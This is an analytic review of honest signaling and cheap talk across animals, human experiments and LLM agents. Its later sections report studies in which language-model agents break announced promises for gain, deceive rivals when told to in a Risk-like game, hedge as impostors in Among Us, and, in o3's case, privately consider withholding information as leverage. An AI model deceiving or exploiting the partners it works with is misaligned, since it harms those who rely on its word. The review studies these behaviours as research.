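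Cleaner wrasse are the clearest example of a signal about cooperation. They eat parasites off larger fish, which let them approach and can easily recognize them by their stripes. The bluestriped fangblenny can take on the colors of a young cleaner, get close to these fish and bite off scales and skin. Cheney and Côté found in 2005 that these attacks succeeded more often where mimics were rarer relative to real cleaners. Where mimics are common, fish that have been bitten have more reason to avoid anything that looks like a cleaner, so fewer may let real cleaners approach.

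Even a genuine cleaner's stripes show only its species, not whether it will cheat. Cleaner wrasse cheat by eating the protective mucus on a fish's skin, which they prefer to the parasites. Bshary and Grutter (2006) found that fish spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behavior they had not seen. These fish were using a record of behavior, as agents do in some of Heller and Mohlin's models. In a separate test, cleaners learned to cooperate more when other fish were watching.

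### Why green beards have kept their meaning

Green-beard genes seem especially easy to exploit because a mutant could keep the mark and stop helping. Fire ants and yeast show two ways real green beards have resisted this.

Keller and Ross (1998) studied fire-ant colonies that have several queens. The gene Gp-9 has two variants, B and b. When a queen without b began to lay eggs, workers killed her, and most of the attackers carried b. They spared queens with one copy of b, apparently recognizing them by smell. Females with two copies usually die young, which helps prevent b from replacing B altogether.

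A cheating lineage would keep the smell but lose the tendency to attack. Later genetic studies found that Gp-9 sits in a block of several hundred genes that rarely mix with their counterparts on the other version of the chromosome. The genes for the smell and for the attack therefore tend to be inherited together, although a mutation could still disable one of them. Cheating may also bring little benefit, because a worker loses little by joining an attack. Carriers favor each other by killing non-carriers, which shows that agents who recognize each other may use this ability against outsiders.

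In yeast, the same protein serves as both the signal and the means of helping. Smukalla and colleagues (2008) showed that the gene FLO1 produces this sticky protein on the cell's surface. Cells that have it form clumps, in which the outer cells shield the inner ones from alcohol and other harmful chemicals. Making the protein slows a cell's growth, so a cell without it could gain by joining a clump. Some do, but cells with the protein stick more firmly to each other, which keeps most of the others out. The protein is close to an index because a cell cannot appear sticky without being sticky.

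A weaker tie between signaling and cooperating can have a similar effect. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* models microbes that cooperate when a chemical signal shows that enough cooperators are nearby. Cooperators give off some of this signal with no extra loss of fitness, while liars lose fitness by making it. Liars appeared only when signaling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and they remained extremely rare even then. Much of this result follows from the assumption that false signals reduce fitness and honest ones do not.

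### From animals to software agents

A fight can expose a crab's weak claw because the crab cannot make itself grip harder. Willingness to cooperate is harder to test because a patient exploiter would cooperate until the test ended. The findings on wasps and crabs therefore apply best to claims about what an AI agent can do, such as solve a certain kind of problem, and much less to claims about whether it will keep a promise.

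The limits on how common deception can become are also weaker for software. A crab population gains bluffers only as fast as its males lose claws, whereas AI exploiters can copy a signal at once. Mimicry would still become less effective as listeners learned to distrust the signal, but a large group of mimics could exploit many of them first. Software listeners do have an advantage over babblers, which have to hear a false alarm repeatedly before they discount it. An agent that detects a false signal can immediately warn every other agent that shares its information.

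Punishment works only if its target keeps the same identity. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, notes that animals of several species, from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys, ignore individuals that often give unreliable signals. He lists anonymous and unaccountable sources among the features of online communication that change the incentives for honesty. A wasp keeps the same face and body from one fight to the next, but a software agent has no body to injure and may be able to return under another name. A penalty therefore has to fall on something the agent cannot easily replace, such as a deposit or its owner's reputation.

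A text message does not tie a sender's signal to its later behavior the way FLO1 ties recognition to help. Agents could come closer by using signals that themselves help the partner, such as paying in advance or delivering part of the work, because an exploiter that copies such a signal has to provide the same help. But an agent can deliver the first part of the work and then stop, whereas a yeast cell stays sticky as long as it has the protein on its surface.

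## Experiments with people

Wasps and crabs mostly signal strength, but people can promise to cooperate. Researchers can set the payoffs, let strangers talk and then record who keeps their word. Promises change people's choices a good deal in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, although in theory a promise with no penalty for breaking it should change nothing.

Sally (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 on social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes with more than two players. On average, talking face to face raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication increased cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a large effect by the standards of psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion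 but only 0.46 for written messages, which are closer to what AI agents exchange.

These averages count cooperative choices but don't show who gained. More cooperation can mean that more pairs work together, or that more people cooperate with partners who then betray them. Telling these apart requires a record of both players' choices.

### Who gained from promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, kept such a record. In their game, an investor decides whether to form a partnership. If the investor stays out, both players get $5. If the investor joins, the partner can either take $14 and leave the investor nothing, or cooperate, which pays the partner $10 and gives the investor a five-in-six chance of $12 ($10 on average). Each pair played once. In some sessions, the partner could first write the investor a message. In other sessions, the payoff for staying out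 was $7, which made trust less attractive.

The table shows the results, along with the average payoffs that their counts imply.

| | $5, no messages | $5, messages | $7, no messages | $7, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners who cooperated | 44% | 67% | 25% | 49% |
| Cooperating partners whom the investor trusted | 45% | 75% | 33% | 63% |
| Defecting partners whom the investor trusted | 64% | 71% | 19% | 32% |
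| Average payoff, investor | $4.22 | $6.31 | $6.23 | $6.78 |
| Average payoff, cooperating partner | $7.25 | $8.75 | $8.00 | $8.88 |
| Average payoff, defecting partner | $10.76 | $11.43 | $8.36 | $9.24 |

Defectors gained from messages in both versions, but no more than cooperators did. In the $5 version, the average cooperating partner gained $1.50 from messages and the average defecting partner gained $0.67. In the $7 version, each gained about $0.88. Defectors gain more than cooperators each time an investor trusts them, but messages increased trust in cooperators much more than in defectors. The comparison is rough because each version had fewer than 50 pairs per condition. Messages also changed who cooperated, so the defectors in sessions with messages were a smaller and perhaps more determined group.

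The promises help explain the result. Across both versions, 38 of the 52 cooperating partners promised to cooperate, so h was 73%. Only 10 of the 39 defecting partners did, a mimicry rate m of 26%, even though a false promise carried no penalty.

Investors showed no sign of detecting false promises. They trusted 8 of the 10 partners who made them and 30 of the 38 who made true ones, almost the same proportion. Ten false promises are too few for a precise estimate, but the promises seem to have been informative mainly because most defectors did not make them, rather than because investors could tell which were true.

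### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt. They assume that people feel bad about giving others less than those others expected. Let e be the chance of cooperation that the partner thinks the investor expects, and let g measure how sensitive the partner is to guilt. Defecting pays $14 but causes guilt worth 10·g·e, so the partner cooperates if

14 − 10·g·e < 10, which means g·e > 0.4

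If the partner thinks the investor expects a 50% chance of cooperation, only a partner with g above 0.8 will cooperate. If a promise raises that expectation to 80%, g only has to be above 0.5. A promise can therefore change the speaker's own incentives by changing what the listener expects, so talk can raise cooperation even if nobody can detect a lie.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the partners to guess what investors had expected. Cooperating partners gave higher guesses in all five treatments. In the $5 version with messages, for example, they guessed 73% on average, while defecting partners guessed 45%. This fits the guilt explanation, but cooperative people may simply assume others expect them to cooperate.

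People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever the listener expects. Vanberg (2008) tried to separate this motive from guilt about disappointing the listener by giving some participants a new partner after the messages, and the results favored a commitment to one's own promise. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found more support for guilt. Their participants, who could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, behaved much as participants did without messages. People seem to feel more bound by a promise they write themselves.

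*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the original experiment under a double-blind procedure gave statistically indistinguishable results, which makes fear of the experimenter's disapproval a less likely explanation. Promises also don't explain all of talk's effect on cooperation. In *Encouraging cooperation*, discussing an unrelated task that required coordination also made people more cooperative, while a sense of belonging to the same group had a relatively weak effect.

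### When honest announcements are not enough

Promises worked less well in an experiment that Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) reported in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*. Students in groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a randomly chosen partner from the group in each round. If both players cooperated, they got 25 points each, and if both defected, they got 10 each. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. A game lasted 20 rounds on average. Players could see how many others had defected in the past, but not who.

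In three treatments, players could announce to the group that they would cooperate, would defect, or were not sure. In one of these, they made announcements every four rounds, and anyone could spend 1 point per round on an audit, which took 10 points from every player whose choice contradicted their announcement. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a player announced cooperation before cooperating and before defecting.

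| Treatment | Announced cooperation, then cooperated (share of all cooperative choices, h) | Announced cooperation, then defected (share of all defections, m) | Announcements of cooperation that players honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements every round | 72% | 48% | 64% |
| Announcements every four rounds, with chances to revise | 90% | 69% | 75% |
| Announcements every four rounds, with audits | 54% | 7% | 89% |

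None of the three treatments raised average cooperation significantly above its level without communication. When players made announcements every round, many used them to deceive. In 124 cases, a player had announced cooperation at some point in a game and seen the other three do the same. In 52 of these cases, the player then defected at least once.

Audits nearly eliminated such deception but did not help cooperators. Many players stopped pledging, and all four players cooperated in a smaller share of rounds with audits than in any other treatment, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Camera and colleagues explain that players who announced "not sure" could defect without a penalty, while those who pledged cooperation had to keep cooperating for four rounds or risk losing points. Players who had announced "not sure" and then defected made 46% of the audit requests.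 A defector who spends 1 point to hold others to their pledges can earn 29, more than the 25 from mutual cooperation.

A low mimicry rate is therefore not enough if the signal binds honest senders but leaves exploiters free. The kind of conditional commitment Dafoe and colleagues describe could avoid this problem, because it would bind a player only if the partner also cooperated.

When students could chat freely for two minutes every four rounds, everyone cooperated in the first round of every game, and average cooperation was more than 30 percentage points higher than in any other treatment. Every group discussed a plan for cooperating, but only 40% discussed punishing defectors. This result comes from a single session with 20 students. Camera and colleagues found that false announcements were common, but they report average earnings by group and not what deceivers earned, so we don't know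 how much the false announcements were worth.

### Telling cooperators from exploiters

People cannot reliably detect lies, so cooperators may have to rely on exploiters' reluctance to tell them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) found that people who judge whether a statement is true are right about 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They believe about 61% of true statements and 53% of lies.

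This skill adds little to the value of a signal. Applying it to every sender would multiply m/h by 0.53/0.61, or 0.87. In the earlier example, where a quarter of agents are cooperators and all of them signal, this would raise the highest mimicry rate at which trust is worthwhile from 67% to about 77%.

People predict someone's behavior somewhat better when they can talk to that person. Students in Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Would-be defectors had a reason to seem cooperative, but the students still predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined them with the original and two other replications. They left out participants who openly said they would defect.

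Across the six studies, the odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for cooperators as for defectors, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied widely, and one of the new experiments found no accuracy. At the average odds ratio, a judge who expects 60% of defectors to cooperate would expect the same of 77% of cooperators. The ratio m/h is then 0.78, which is above the limit of 2/3 in the earlier example, so trusting these judgments would not be worthwhile there.

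A stricter judge could do better. If the same odds ratio holds, a judge who expects cooperation from only 20% of defectors would expect it from 35% of cooperators, which lowers m/h to 0.57. Trust would then be worthwhile, but the judge would turn away most cooperators. Sparks and colleagues found that people instead predict cooperation too often.

What people say about the coming game may be an important clue to whether they will cooperate. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked for ten minutes without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. About two thirds of their later choices were cooperative, but the students could not predict each other's choices better than chance. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing one's arms and touching one's face, did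 not predict defection either. This is a problem for Frank's argument that involuntary signs of emotion let honest people find each other, at least if those signs should be visible in ordinary conversation.

These prediction studies measure whether people guess correctly, but they do not show whether acting on the guesses would raise cooperators' earnings or reduce exploiters'. Sparks and colleagues, for example, did not let participants refuse to play with someone they distrusted.

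A British television game show provides evidence from much larger stakes. Two finalists discuss a jackpot and then secretly choose to split or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) reports little sign that players cooperate more when they have reason to expect their opponent to cooperate. If they don't, talk that only makes each player more confident that the other will split may do little to increase cooperation at these stakes.

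In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) found that contestants who gave an explicit, unconditional promise were more likely to cooperate than those who made implicit or conditional statements. They suggest that defectors prefer statements they can later present as true. A listener could use this difference in wording without reading the speaker's face. But all contestants talk before choosing, so we cannot tell from the shows whether cooperators or exploiters would do better without talk.

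### Signals that cost something

In some experiments, people can spend money to show that they are trustworthy. In *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), participants could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Strangers then entrusted more money to participants who had punished, and those participants also returned more of it. Punishing was a weaker signal when participants could show their trustworthiness by helping someone instead.

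This design comes close to the problem of cooperative intent because people were signaling trustworthiness. Punishers were better partners on average. However, participants did not play repeatedly with the chance to adapt, so the experiment does not show how long this would remain true if exploiters learned that punishing someone wins trust.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, gave people that chance. They also tested whether a signal must be costly for honest senders to stay honest, or only has to cost liars more. In each of 20 rounds, a computer made some of the 196 students high-quality senders and others low-quality senders. Each sender chose between two symbols, and a receiver then decided whether to reward the sender with 1,200 Hungarian forints. The receiver also got 1,200 forints for rewarding a high-quality sender or refusing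 a low-quality one.

The main comparison was how much more one symbol, the strong signal, cost than the other.

| Extra cost of the strong signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

In the last case, a low-quality sender would pay 1,500 extra for a reward of 1,200, while a high-quality sender would pay only 200 extra. By the final rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong signal, compared with under 10% of low-quality ones.

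The researchers separately varied the price of the strong signal for high-quality senders, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100 forints for sending it. In line with the theory, this made no significant difference to honesty.

Receivers still made the right decision only 58% of the time. They rewarded more than a third of the senders who used the weak signal, and many high-quality senders never used the strong one. The experiment tracked rewards to both high- and low-quality senders, so it shows that the difference in costs shifted rewards toward the high-quality ones. But the computer assigned quality and the experimenters set the costs. For signals of cooperative intent, someone would first have to find an act that is a greater burden for exploiters than for cooperators.

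### Dispositions that AI agents may lack

Talk helped in these experiments largely because of human motives that a software agent may not have. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, being able to send messages raised the share of cooperating partners from 34% to 57% across both versions. Guilt and a wish to keep one's word could explain this increase. Messages would not change the behavior of an agent that always defects.

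The same motives probably kept the mimicry rate low. In the $7 version, an investor gains from trusting a promise only if at least 70% of those who make it cooperate. Among the students, 83% did. In the sessions without messages, only 25% of partners cooperated. If the same share cooperated when messages were allowed, and every partner promised to, only 25% of promises would be kept and a sensible investor would ignore them.

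People also find some lies uncomfortable, which may be why defectors on game shows hedge. They cannot fully control their faces and voices, and some seem to prefer honesty even when it earns them nothing. In the experiment by Számadó and colleagues, students tried to give the two symbols different meanings even when both cost the same, perhaps because they expected to be receivers in later rounds. An agent that always plays the same role has less reason to keep a signal informative.

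A language model trained on human writing may reproduce some of these dispositions, but developers can train it either to keep promises or to break them, and an owner can run thousands of copies of whichever version earns more. Employers cannot remove their employees' sense of guilt so easily. Promise-keeping therefore has to be tested in each AI agent, under the instructions and incentives it will have in use.

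## Experiments with AI agents

Before language models could write convincing promises, researchers studied messaging between agents that learned entirely by trial and error, doing more of whatever had earned them reward. Sending a message did not reduce an agent's reward, and the symbols had no meaning until the agents found a use for them. The agents felt no guilt and had not learned from human text, so their behavior shows what such messages do when only the payoffs give agents a reason to send or act on them.

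### Agents that learned to talk from scratch

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each kind of item, but not how much the other did. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could accept the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. In some versions the agents saw each other's proposals, and in others they saw only strings of symbols with no fixed meaning.

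The table shows how much of the highest possible joint value the pairs obtained.

| What an agent's reward counted | No channel | Free messages | Free messages and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own items | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Both agents' items | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The selfish agents babbled, mostly repeating a single symbol. They did better when they could see each other's proposals, because an accepted proposal binds the agent that made it to that division. Nonbinding messages helped only the agents that shared a reward, which had no reason to lie. These agents gained little, since they obtained 95% of the value without any communication channel. In a further experiment, one agent negotiated with members of a community who cared about that agent's reward to different degrees. Cao and colleagues found that knowing which member it faced could help the agent.

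*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes a game in which the agents' interests could range from shared to opposed. Selfish agents trained with standard learning methods communicated even when they partly competed, and they communicated more when their interests were closer, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. The paper distinguishes communication from manipulation and concludes that communication emerges only if both sides benefit.

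Speakers can also learn to be informative if their training rewards it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for messages that changed what others did. If p(a|m) is the chance that a listener takes action a after message m, and p(a) is its average over all the messages the speaker might have sent, the bonus is

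Σ p(a|m) · ln(p(a|m) / p(a))

Suppose a listener goes left half of the time on average, but 90% of the time after the message it received. The speaker earns 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the listener ignores the message, the speaker earns 0.

Agents trained this way collected more reward as a group in two games about shared resources. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages can influence a listener only if they help it, because a listener that learns only from its own reward will ignore messages that do not raise that reward. Optimists make the same argument about the option to ignore, and the agents that messages influenced most did tend to earn more. But in one of the two games, the best results came from speakers whose only reward for their messages was the bonus. Such a speaker has no motive to lie, because it gains nothing from a listener's mistake. The result shows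 that listeners can learn to use messages from this kind of speaker, which is a much easier problem than the one cooperators face.

### An honest player that people distrusted

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies, but only one can win outright, and nothing enforces their agreements. Cicero, an AI system that Meta introduced in 2022, plays the game and negotiates in ordinary English. It plans its moves and then writes messages that reflect the plan.

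*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. The human players marked their own lies and the incoming messages they believed to be lies. A program also compared what players said with the moves they made.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
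|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that changed the recipient's move | 10.9% | 21.1% |

The count of broken commitments is rough, because in a check, only about half of the cases the program flagged were real. Still, Cicero seems to have kept its word at least as well as people did, and people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They also marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

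Players were poor at telling who was lying. Of the 45 lies people told each other, the recipients caught five, or 11%, and they also flagged 7% of the messages that were not lies. Players could recognize Cicero fairly reliably by the end of a game, so they may have judged it more by the kind of player it was than by what it wrote. A cooperator with an honest record can fail to win trust for the same reason.

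Cicero's messages contributed little to its victories. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages. Sending meaningful messages instead of random ones added at most 0.2 to a player's number of supply centers, the territories that decide the game, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero is therefore weak evidence about how much an exploiter can gain from skill at signaling.

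### One word, and one liar

Language models already share a vocabulary, so they do not have to invent signals. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested how much this helps in a stag hunt with four players. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing. A player should therefore hunt the stag only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will too. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 67% likely to hunt the stag.

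In groups of four different models, no model hunted the stag, the cooperative choice, without communication. When each model could first broadcast a single word, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%. In groups of two same-family pairs, communication raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both OpenAI models, went from no cooperation to full cooperation when they could communicate.

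The effect is large, but the test was easy. A hare hunter in this game gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no motive to lie, unlike a hare hunter in the two-player version used so far. The prompts also named the game, described a successful stag hunt as the best collective outcome and asked each agent for a word that would help it coordinate with the others. Some of the improvement may have come from this wording.

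El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put a liar into the same game. One of the four players said "stag" but hunted hare in all five rounds. The rules require all four players to hunt the stag, so the group could never succeed, but the experiment still shows how the other three players responded. The table shows how often they hunted the stag.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
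|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One constant liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two constant liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar that defects half of the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

With a constant liar in the group, a stag hunter always gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3, so each model's average payoff shows how often it stopped trusting and hunted hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 per round, so they hunted hare about 81% of the time. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45, so they hunted hare only 15% of the time. They usually kept hunting stag, although the history they were given showed that it had failed every time.

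An agent that stops trusting the messages after being betrayed in the first round gets 0 in that round and 3 in each of the other four, an average of 2.4. This is almost exactly what Mixtral and DeepSeek earned. Ignoring the messages from the start would earn 3, only 0.6 more per round, and would give up the chance of earning 10. If everyone except the liars follows the messages, trusting until the first betrayal beats ignoring them when more than 8% of groups contain no liar. For an agent that never stops trusting, more than 30% of groups must contain no liar. Being able to ignore a channel is therefore valuable, but two of the four models hardly did so.

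The liar sabotaged its group rather than exploiting it, earning 3 per round when it could have earned 10 by hunting the stag in a group that cooperated. The liar that defected half of the time earned 2.64, slightly more than its partners' 2.37. The margins of error are about 0.8 and 0.7, so this advantage may be due to chance, and both figures are far below the 8.0 that players averaged in groups without a liar. Such a liar might suit an owner who wants a rival's agents to fail, but not one who wants to profit from their trust.

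Groups without a liar also failed when they were told that some messages were hidden. El Mir and colleagues told some groups that each agent could see only its two neighbors' messages, and these groups succeeded in 5% of rounds. In other groups, a central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. Groups that knew this never succeeded. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, the success rates were 100% in the first arrangement and 80% in the second. They conclude that agents became wary because they knew that some players' intentions were hidden from them. But the prompts that didn't mention the hidden messages also left out the number of players, and they raised success from 70% to 100% even in groups where everyone saw every message, so some of the difference must have another cause.

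### When defecting pays

Talk helped less in a game where each player gains by holding back. Madmoun and Lahlou gave each of four agents 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot became 1.6 tokens, which the four players shared equally, so the player who gave it got back only 0.4. After each round, players could pay to punish each other.

Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% of tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Since every contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, punishment must have removed more than the extra contributions added. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A rise in cooperative behavior can therefore leave a group worse off, though the averages do not show whether the agents that exploited the cooperators benefited.

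In another version, where the pot was multiplied by 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. However, with four players, this multiplier returns every token to its contributor in full, so players gain nothing by holding back and there is no social dilemma.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) obtained a more encouraging result in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They used four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the two-player games used so far. Pairs of agents played ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the prompts did not name the games.

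The main question was whether messages make agents' actions more consistent. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Consistency alone wouldn't help cooperators, because an agent can defect consistently, but mutual cooperation also rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 per round.

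Part of the improvement came from messages making some models switch actions less often. Without messages, two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched more than 90% of the time, and when both partners alternated, they were usually in step. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who alternate in step average a payoff of 2 per round, while steady cooperation gives them 3. Messages reduced switching by only 8 and 15 percentage points in the other two models, which switched much less to begin with. Under some descriptions of the games, such as interactions within a team, messages increased switching.

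Lorè and colleagues also found that an agent's response to a cooperative or self-interested message depended on what its partner had just done. In repeated games, agents may therefore consider a partner's past behavior when they interpret its messages. This could protect them against an exploiter that always sends friendly messages, but the agents in the experiment all had the same instructions, and none was told to exploit its partner.

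Agents that communicate successfully may still break a promise when they would gain by it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, would act as they had announced in six single-round games. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, then chose its action in private. Models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by doing so.

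These figures do not give a mimicry rate, because the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. People in Charness and Dufwenberg's later experiment also seemed to feel little obligation to keep a ready-made promise. Some of the broken promises were also harmless, because the researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible group would make. For example, if three players all promise to do a chore that needs only one of them, a player that withdraws saves effort without hurting anyone.

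In other games, including one where players contributed to a common pot, breaking a promise for profit always lowered the group's total. Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who gained and report that most served the model's own interest.

For most of the models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness that a promise was being broken. An agent would behave this way if it picked the highest payoff and ignored its own announcement. It may not intend to deceive, but a listener still learns nothing from its promises unless the payoffs favor keeping them.

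### Lying in order to win

The clearest case of lying that helped the liar comes from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to capture, and the first to hold both wins. Players can negotiate in private, send troops to help each other and break any agreement. The researchers changed one player's instructions or options and compared its win rate with that of an unchanged player over 162 starting positions.

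| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiate with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| None | 22.2% |
| Press for better deals | 30.9% |
| Seek more help from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Instructing the player to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%. The player still kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%, which means many of its lies did not involve breaking a deal. For example, a player can mislead an ally about its goals and still send the troops it promised.

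Deception and hard bargaining both helped (32.7% and 30.9%), and the difference is too small to show that lying works better than asking for more. The models were easy to bargain with, accepting the first offer in about two thirds of their deals. People accepted the first offer less often and promised far less military help, and they won 41.5% of their games against similar opponents.

The experiment changed only one player at a time, so it shows what an agent gains from being more deceptive than its rivals. Whether better signaling helps cooperative agents more than exploitative ones depends on what happens when everyone has the skill. If all four players became better liars, their win rates could not all rise, because a game has at most one winner. For the same reason, the game cannot show the main benefit of cooperation, which is that both partners end up better off.

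In the first row of the table, a player that could not negotiate won little more than half as often as one that could, even though nobody could lie to it. Its opponents could still make deals with each other. Ignoring a channel can therefore hurt a player's chances in a group, even when the channel is full of deception. The researchers did not test a game in which nobody could talk, so this result does not show that having the channel made players better off.

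Lying was much less useful in Among Us, a game in which a few hidden impostors try to kill the other players before they finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 games with copies of Llama 3.2, an older model. Impostors rarely lied outright and mostly gave vague or hedged answers, much as contestants on the British game show avoided explicit promises. Deception became more common under suspicion, but it was not reliably linked to winning.

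Deception could still have helped impostors despite that weak link. Impostors already under suspicion are more likely both to deceive and to lose, which could hide any benefit of deception. Testing this would require changing how much impostors deceive, as the conquest experiment did.

Discussion did not help the honest side much either. Impostors won most of the games, and the number and length of discussions had little to do with whether the crew won. Crews that voted out more players won more often. The crew had plenty of messages but little ability to tell which ones to believe. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the vagueness to a conflict between training for truthfulness and the goal of winning. If they are right, training for truthfulness restrains exploiters, but later training could weaken that restraint.

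In a third game, communication helped the group even though some messages were false. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere collapsed, every agent lost. If an agent with five military units attacks one with three, it is left with two military units and can take up to two units of the loser's industry. In some versions, agents announced whom they would attack next.

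Agents misled each other about their attacks even when they had no permission to lie. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayals. Announcements lowered the risk of extinction but did not end the fighting. The biosphere also lasted longer when agents had both information about its condition and a record of how well their neighbors' past announcements had matched their actions. These results are for whole groups, so they do not show whether agents that lied did better than those that did not.

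Bhandary and colleagues told the agents that green industry would renew the biosphere, but in the game it could only slow the losses. Agents that depleted the biosphere may have been acting on this false belief rather than putting their own gains first, which limits what the game can show about sustainability.

### When agents do not share

All of these experiments concern what agents say when a lie might help or hurt them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the conflict of interest and found that some agents still failed to help. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sending a piece did not affect the sender's earnings, and every agent was told to maximize the group's revenue.

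With perfect cooperation, a group could complete about 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, groups of o3-mini 50%, and groups of o3, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time.

| Model | Normal game | Requests sent automatically | Requests answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
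| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for information and use it, but it did poorly at answering other agents' requests. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although there was nothing to bargain for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It completed far fewer tasks when the system sent the requests than when the agents wrote their own, so how readily it shared information seems to have depended on how the requests arrived.

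A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the optimum. Instructing o3 to send whatever others asked for, request what it needed and submit finished tasks at once raised its output by 83%. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, o3 resembles a population in which h is low because agents choose not to send the signal, so teaching them to write more convincing messages would not raise h.

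### Which games and which models

The experiments that recorded payoffs differ in whether a liar had anything to gain, and they tested models of very different ability.

| Experiment | Could a liar gain by being believed? | Effect on payoffs | Models tested include |
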